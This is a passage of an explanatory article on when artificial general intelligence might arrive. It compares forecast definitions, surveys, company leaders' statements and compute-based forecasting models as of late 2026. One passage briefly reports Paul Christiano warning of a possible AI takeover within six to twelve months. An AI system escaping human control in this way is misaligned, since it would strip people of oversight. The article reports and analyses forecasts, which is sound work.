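# When artificial general intelligence could arrive, and how compute cost, access and institutions change the date

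## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds capable people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree about the exact threshold and about when AI will reach it.

Today's leading systems need compute, meaning calculation and the chips that supply it, for both training and use. During training, computers spend months adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it performs well on a vast body of text and practice tasks. This is a very large one-time cost. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per task, but the cost recurs with every use. A company can therefore finish training a system that it cannot yet afford to run for many customers.

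No test for AGI is generally accepted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight current definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. One is performing most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another is a score across ten cognitive domains, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57 percent. A much more demanding one is economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement about dates to differences in definition, but not all of it, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

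A forecast of AGI consists of a milestone, a date and the conditions under which the forecaster expects the date to hold, but headlines tend to include only the date.

### Reading the date

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The probabilities from today through a given year add up to the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which this running total reaches 50 percent. The total reaches 25 percent in the 25th percentile year and 75 percent in the 75th percentile year, so half of the probability lies between them. The mode is the most likely single year, and it can fall well before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 12 percent and 2030 10 percent, and spreads the remaining 43 percent thinly over later decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030.

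Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape, because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can come very late. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, but the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.

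Confusing the mode with the median has already misled newspaper readers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The year 2027 was the mode of lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, but his median had already slipped to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later overstated how far the group had moved because they compared the old mode with a new median.

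The format of a survey question also changes the forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and named the years; the others received fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and named the probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For the same milestone, the 50 percent point was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. The team did not know which method was more accurate and gave them equal weight. A difference of a few years between two surveys' medians may therefore mean very little.

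### What counts as arrival

The milestone in that survey was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether they were being used. The definition is very demanding because it includes physical work and excludes machines that do the work better than people but cost more.

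The same survey had a second milestone, full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast put it almost 70 years after the first milestone, although the two sound nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that some respondents may have read a question about feasibility as one about adoption. Sarma and colleagues also bring in adoption, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording excludes that requirement. They also give HLMI an older and easier definition, under which machines need only match a typical human in most professions, so two forecasts of HLMI can refer to different events.

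Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can check. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had drawn about 1,900 forecasters by December 2026, and a copy of the question on a rival platform, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces the rules. One unified system must

- pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges, who may exchange text, images and audio, try hard to unmask it;
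- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75 percent in every subject;
- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A single demonstration is enough for the conversation and the model car. A credible statement by the developer or a majority of a three-person committee can also settle the question. The date that counts is when the system is first publicly described, regardless of its price or whether anyone outside the company can use it. Sarma and colleagues expect such narrow, checkable targets to produce earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), also on Metaculus, has easier requirements, and in October 2025 the community's estimate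 for it was more than five years earlier than for the full version.

The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones inside a leading AI company. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that the company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Only TED-AI is a form of AGI in the usual sense, because AC and SAR concern one industry's work. An AI can meet any of these three definitions without being on sale.

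The choice that defines AC and SAR is a less demanding test than "full automation" suggests, because a company might rather lose its engineers than its AI even while the engineers still did some things better. The blog Planned Obsolescence uses "parity" for the stage at which removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. Parity comes after adequacy, when AI alone can make any progress, however slowly, and before supremacy, when people only get in the way, as they now do in computer chess. In 2026, Planned Obsolescence estimated that adequacy in AI research was very close and that parity was perhaps a couple of years further off. It also warned that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

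### The LEAP definition, clause by clause

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry and policy specialists, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey round from April and May 2026, which used an unusually explicit definition of AGI.

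The system must be "commercially available". A model that a developer keeps for its own staff does not count, however capable it is.

It must outperform a 90th percentile professional as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as workers become more productive with AI. This is a lower standard of skill than TED-AI's, which is the top expert.

To meet the milestone, AI must surpass strong professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors. Surpassing them in law, accounting and software but falling short in one small specialism would not be enough.

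By this definition, AGI must outperform people on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. People could still do the remaining tenth, so every profession could still employ them, possibly for the tasks that delay all the others.

The inference cost of LEAP's system must be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. If an hour of a professional's work costs $80, the AI's inference may cost up to $400 for the same work. HLMI would have to do it for less than $80. LEAP's system could therefore meet the definition and still be too expensive for most employers to have much reason to switch, unless they value its speed or round-the-clock availability.

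Finally, the forecast concerns the year in which more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. They may agree only some time after it arrives, because they need evidence from a great many occupations. They could also agree too soon if a striking product persuaded them. The blogger titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how a forecast of the panel's verdict can differ from a forecast of the event, using another LEAP question about whether progress by 2030 would be "rapid". For example, someone might give rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expect the panel to call progress rapid 90 percent of the time if it is and 20 percent of the time if it is not. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent. The institute corrected its description of that question but defended asking about the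 panel's verdict, arguing that researchers can later score such forecasts for accuracy. That is an advantage, but it means that each forecast depends on how the forecaster expects the panel to judge AI progress, as well as on the progress they expect.

A footnote in the institute's report defines AGI in yet another way, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires greater skill and drops the cost limit.

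LEAP's median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Under the same assumption, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 2039 and 2065. These figures imply an overall chance of only about 40 percent (half of 80 percent) by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. This arithmetic is rough, because each published figure is a median across experts and the medians may come from different people, but dropping the assumption makes the median year several years later.

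### The conditions

Some forecasts assume that certain events will not happen. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A world war would presumably violate that condition, but it is less clear whether a law halting the training of large models would. The question about full automation of labour did not include this instruction, which may explain some of the gap between the answers to the two questions.

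The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting practice in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. Their documentation implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. Their later forecasts would describe what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns. The group's November update used a slightly different condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, this excludes fewer slowdowns, because a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow AI without being intended to.

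Metaculus and LEAP attach no comparable condition, so their forecasters have to weigh everything that could intervene. Users of the Metaculus question list a war over Taiwan, a collapse in funding and American regulation among the factors that might move the date. Comparing such a forecast with a conditional one requires an extra step:

P(arrival by 2030) = P(arrival by 2030 if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival by 2030 if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

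Suppose a forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2030 a 60 percent chance without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one, and gives a slowdown itself a 50 percent chance. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40 percent. With the same view of the technology, the forecaster's median date conditional on no slowdown is before the end of 2030, and the unconditional median is after it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the general point that timelines become longer if companies or governments act together to limit the pace.

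### One system, three dates

"Arrival" can refer to several dates, even when the milestone and the conditions are fixed. The capability date is when a system, public or not, first meets the milestone. The affordability date is when running it costs no more than a stated multiple of the cost of the human labour it replaces. The availability date is when people and firms outside the developer can use it.

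An invented case, which leaves physical work aside, shows how far apart these can be. A company finishes training a system in March 2028 that matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At first it needs $4,000 of compute to do what a professional does in an hour for $80, which is fifty times the human cost. Engineers then cut the running cost by two-thirds each year. It falls to five times the human cost after about 2.1 years, in April 2030, and matches the human cost after about 3.6 years, in October 2031. The company publishes a description of the system in July 2028 but uses it only for its own research until January 2033, when it opens the system to customers after long safety tests and a wait for a government licence. In September 2033, most LEAP panellists agree that the system is AGI.

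| Milestone | What settles the date | Date in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| TED-AI | The system exists inside the company | March 2028 |
| Metaculus "general AI" | The company describes the system publicly | July 2028 |
| HLMI | The system becomes cheaper than human workers | October 2031 |
| LEAP's AGI | The system is on sale within the cost limit, and most panellists agree | September 2033 |

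Four forecasters could give dates more than five years apart for this system and all be right. The order of the dates can also change. If the company had sold access from the first day at $4,000 an hour, the availability date would have come two years before the affordability date. LEAP's definition requires both availability and affordability, so it cannot be met before the later of the two dates.

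The 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* similarly contrasted a human-level AI that costs $1,000 an hour, which would be a laboratory curiosity, with one that costs $1 an hour, which would be "profoundly transformative". It also treated cost, the number of copies that the world's chips could run, and adoption as separate questions. Sarma and colleagues likewise distinguish the existence of a capability from its use in products and workflows, and put measurable effects on society later still. So an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

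Which date matters depends on the concern. A few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon, according to the essay, so the capability date matters most for that risk. AI that speeds up its own development might need thousands or millions of copies running at once, so its timing also depends on cost and chip supply, even if the public never gets access. Large changes across the economy would take many millions of copies, probably with robot bodies.

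## The range of forecasts in late 2026

As of late 2026, forecasts for AGI range from "already here" to the second half of the century. The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies or follow them closely, and the latest dates come from large panels of experts.

### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, which Kanchwala translates into roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon'*. In June his forecast was three to five years, give or take one, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In August 2025 it was five to ten years, in a remark the Forecasting Research Institute collected in *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

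Some of that shrinkage comes from the passing of time. In calendar terms, his window was 2030 to 2035 in August 2025, mid-2029 to mid-2031 in June 2026, and late 2028 to late 2029 in October. The start of the window is now less than two years earlier and the end about six years earlier, so the main change is that he no longer expects a long wait. Kanchwala warns that news outlets disagree about what he said in early 2026.

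Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He wants evidence of original thought and gives little weight to high scores on fixed sets of test questions, which he attributes to tuning for narrow tasks (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). His "Einstein test" would give a system only the science of the early twentieth century and check whether it could work out relativity unaided. 程 describes a knowledge cut-off of 1901 with the discoveries of 1905 as the target, while Kanchwala describes a cut-off of 1911 with general relativity as the target. Either version sets a far higher bar than the 90th percentile professional in LEAP's definition. However, Hassabis sets no price limit, so a single expensive machine inside Google could pass.

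Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Two months later his company told the US government to expect systems by 2027 that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. His more recent statements are less specific about dates. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (Amodei, 2026). In September he argued for slowing down, because even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would give safety research time to reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). His argument suggests that he doesn't think those levels are decades away, although it is not a forecast.

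OpenAI's leaders contradict one another. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. By September 2026 he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Days later Greg Brockman, the president, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). That same week, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive considered the work 80 percent done and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.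 None of these statements comes with a test that an outsider could apply, so they cannot settle whether AGI has arrived under any of the definitions above.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, made the most sweeping predictions. In December 2024 he thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person by the end of 2025 and perhaps all people by 2027 or 2028. He put the chance of it surpassing everyone combined by 2030 at about 100 percent. In August 2025 he agreed with a social media user's claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. That prediction covers physical work and adoption as well as capability, so it goes well beyond what Hassabis or Amodei forecast.

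Company leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but their predictions also help them raise money. Even so, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that they had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

### The AI Futures Project's November revision

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update by Lifland and colleagues made only small changes. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

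On 10 November Lifland and colleagues said they all now thought SAR likely to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, so the median date for TED-AI could fall on either side of the start of 2028.

Their main reason was a report in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted that Amodei was calling for restraint at the same time. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

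They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
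| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The closeness of these dates supports them less than it seems to, because the methods share evidence, much of it from one company. The second method also relies on people's own estimates of their productivity, which the forecasters admit may be too high. Some of the dates may instead be too late, since most of the simple extrapolations leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring. The full model gives a later date than February if its runs must also match the much smaller acceleration of May 2026. The group published in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors, and was still unsure why its August model had been so far off.

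### Other revisions in November

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revision but thought some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at less than 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He was cautious because past measurements are noisy, and a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating produces a large error in the date. He advised people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and also for the possibility that it doesn't arrive.

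Mowshowitz also reported the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him. Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. He was warning about how soon people might lose control, which does not mean that his median date for AGI is mid-2027. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything, so his date for AGI can hardly be later.

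All these revisions came within two weeks of the METR report. They are best read as several responses to one piece of evidence, and people would probably reverse them all if the estimate turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz was impatient with the revisions because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thought people should have changed their forecasts then.

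### The expert panel

LEAP's panellists gave their AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. When the panel was introduced in 2025, it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it arrives by then. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a conditional median of 2047.

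The experts' 25th percentile is 2039. A quarter of 80 percent is 20 percent, so the typical expert gave AGI only about a one in five chance by then. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give TED-AI at least a 35 percent chance of arriving more than a decade earlier. The two sets of forecasts barely overlap, and comparing only their medians would understate the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked these experts to place AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24 percent chance to level 9, which is comparable to agriculture, and 11 percent to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35 percent chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's, compared with roughly 20 percent for AGI by about the same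 date. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from averages and the second is a median, but it suggests that some panellists think AI could transform the world without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

The forecasters were also too cautious about the near future. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, most of the increase that the forecasters predicted for the end of the year had already happened.

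The AI Impacts survey produced a similar date, with a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047. Its answers are now three years old, so they are not fresh support for LEAP's.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress. Commentators soon pointed out that the panellists had not given those probabilities. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer.

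The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, so each answer is a predicted share of votes. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may think victory 80 or 90 percent likely, but that probability can't be worked out from the vote share alone. Similarly, two panellists who both answer "30 percent" may differ greatly in how confident they are of that number.

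The right answer also depends on how the institute scores it. By titotal's calculation, someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance and trusts the panel's judgement should answer about 35 percent if the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it does in LEAP, but about 20 percent if the penalty is the size of the error. Few people would work this out during a survey with scenario descriptions more than three pages long. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

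In the corrected report, the average expert predicts that 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's researchers, argued that the problem did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but thought this question was important because few others in the survey covered AI progress as a whole.

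A commenter who had helped to raise the issue also objected that even the slow scenario was wildly optimistic. That scenario includes household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. At the time, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism thought a humanoid for household chores was about ten years away. The commenter put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. If the slowest option is already ambitious, it may pull answers towards faster progress. But slow robotics mainly supports late dates for milestones that include physical work, such as HLMI or Musk's replacement of all jobs. It has little bearing on TED-AI or LEAP's AGI, which exclude it.

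LEAP's AGI forecast does not have the vote-share problem, because the institute asked for a probability and a year.

### The forecasts side by side

The dates in the table below are medians only where labeled. Company leaders rarely say whether they mean a median, a most likely date or an early possibility.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI, with no stated test | Personal judgement | Already reached |
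| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Personal judgement | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Better than almost all people at almost everything | Personal judgement | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no stated test | Personal judgement | Probably by January 2029 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | More intelligent than all people combined | Personal judgement | About 100% by 2030 |
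| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Extrapolations, a model and judgement, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | As for SAR | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Personal judgement | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Personal judgement | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
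| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Personal judgement | By 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters (60 at launch) | April to May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| LEAP experts (more than 300 at launch) | April to May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | Survey | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | HLMI | Survey, with a curve fitted to each person's answers | 50% by 2047 |

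### Why some say 2027 and others 2050

In the middle of its range, the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts forecast AGI about 22 years later, or nearly 30 years later without the assumption that it arrives this century. Rough estimates show how much of the 22-year gap could come from differences in timing, conditions and definitions.

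LEAP's survey closed six months before the METR report. Forecasters who saw the report moved their dates earlier by roughly one to three years. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved from the end of 2028 to some point in 2027. In April, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2030. By November, Lifland thought that SAR, normally the later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. A three-year shift would move the LEAP experts' forecast to 2047. They could shift by more, since their dates are later, but they have changed their views slowly so far. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their expected level of impact by only 0.2 on the ten-level scale, and superforecasters by 0.39.

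The assumption of no deliberate slowdown also explains some of the difference, since a forecaster who allows for slowdowns will have a later median. How much later depends on how long the slowdown lasts, and Amodei was hoping for a year or two. For slowdowns alone to push the median to 2050, the forecaster would have to see at least a 50% chance that people will hold AI back for more than twenty years.

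The forecasts also define the milestone differently. In the invented case earlier, LEAP's conditions on sale, price and agreement delayed the date by five and a half years. TED-AI requires a higher standard of skill, which makes its own date later and narrows the gap. Taken literally, the definitions probably explain several years of the gap, but not two decades.

People may not take these definitions literally, though. The unexplained gap of almost 70 years between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" in the AI Impacts survey suggests how much wording can matter. The phrase "every primarily non-physical occupation" in LEAP's definition may push answers much later than its content justifies. Giving a random half of the panel the TED-AI definition instead would show how large this effect is.

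The panel's mix of professions matters less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison cannot show whether people inside those companies think differently. Forecasters who publish detailed AI timelines are also not a random sample, and many of them took early AGI seriously before they built any model.

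Timing might account for three years of the 22-year gap, a slowdown for two, and the milestone for five or six, which adds up to about ten or eleven years. These guesses are generous, apart from the possible effect of wording, and they still leave half the gap unexplained.

Much of the remaining difference seems to come from disagreement about what happens after AI becomes very good at software and research. Mowshowitz expects a company with SAR to use it to build better AI, so that TED-AI follows quickly, and the AI Futures Project also puts the two milestones close together. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, but did not expect AGI until 2050. A twenty-year gap is reasonable if each profession presents its own difficulties, or if research must wait for chips and slow experiments however many AI researchers a company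 can run, but it is far too long if automated research speeds up everything after it.

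## How forecasting models turn compute into a date

Several of the earlier dates come from models that calculate how far automated research would speed up progress, and most of these models start from one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a system. It equals the money spent multiplied by the calculations each dollar buys. Software efficiency is the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches last year's level of capability with a third of the calculations, software efficiency has tripled, and a training run of 10^26 calculations now achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^26 last year. A forecaster therefore has to project spending, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms.

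The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires, projects how fast effective compute grows, and reads off the date when the projection crosses the requirement. With steady growth, this takes one line:

years to arrival = log(requirement ÷ today's effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose the milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, and each year training compute doubles and software efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year and reaches the requirement in 7.7 years. If the requirement is ten times larger, the milestone arrives only 1.3 years later. With the original requirement but software efficiency growing 30 percent a year, the wait is 14.5 years. Errors in a growth rate compound, so they can matter more than a large error in the requirement.

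The formula's weakness is that measuring how much an algorithm has improved requires a way to tell when two systems are equally capable. The AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the score. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. They also acknowledged that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

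### Models based on the brain

The first forecasters to use this approach based the compute requirement on the human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when computers would match it. According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s.

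A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, which is more than the compute needed to run one. Cotra projected how much developers would spend on a training run and how many calculations a dollar would buy, and counted expected algorithmic progress as extra training compute. The median date was 2050.

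The projections of spending and hardware prices were fairly accurate. In a retrospective quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. They underestimated algorithmic progress, though, assuming that software efficiency would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200 percent multiplies it by 243, so this error alone would make a five-year projection of effective compute about 65 times too low. Cotra had taken the 30 percent figure mainly from a single study of progress on one image-recognition task.

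Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model keeps the brain-based requirement but lets AI speed up its own development. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The user chooses how much effective compute AI needs to do 20 percent of these tasks and how much it needs to do all of them. As effective compute grows between those two levels, AI takes over more tasks, which adds to the total research effort. The added effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute further.

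Automating research tasks can bring the date forward a lot. If AI does half of the tasks in no time and people concentrate on the other half, research goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 percent, it goes ten times as fast. Real gains would be smaller, partly because experiments still need chips. The model also assumes that each software improvement takes more research than the one before, so research accelerates only if the extra effort from AI grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty.

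With Davidson's own settings, the model's forecast for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithms then advanced faster than Davidson had assumed, and with newer data the model's median is in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median inputs. These results are now mainly historical, but the idea that automated research feeds back into effective compute carried over into the model behind the most prominent 2027 forecasts.

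### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 and argued that benchmark results had become better evidence about the requirement for AGI than comparisons with the brain. The model still projects training compute, but in most of its runs, more than half of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

The model's first stage combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into a total supply of coding labour, which grows as AI learns to do more kinds of coding task. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC).

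Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but the company still has to decide which ones are worth running. The next stage covers research taste, the group's term for choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's judgement and so becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how good AI's judgement already is when AC arrives, how quickly it improves and how much automated coding speeds up research when experimental compute is limited.

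In the final stage, AIs do AI research without human help. A runaway acceleration requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the last. That depends on whether better judgement, which gets more progress out of each experiment, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding useful ideas. With Lifland's December inputs, improvements in judgement alone caused a runaway in 38 percent of runs. In other runs, the acceleration faded until the company obtained more chips. The August 2026 version made very fast takeoffs less likely because it included the time a company needs to train a new model before benefiting from a better algorithm.

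The group runs the model many times, drawing inputs at random from each forecaster's ranges, and gets a spread of dates. The forecasters then adjust this spread by judgement. In December, Lifland moved the median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August, Brendan Halstead's inputs gave AC a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030. Halstead considered this overconfident and cut it to 60 percent.

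### Three ways to fix the requirement for coding

No existing system is an AC, so nobody can measure how much effective compute one needs. The group instead extrapolates a measurable quantity to a level that an AC would plausibly have. It first used time horizon, then added uplift and revenue in August 2026.

**Time horizon.** A simplified version of this method, in calendar time, starts from METR's May 2026 result of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent success. If AC needs a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until June 2029.

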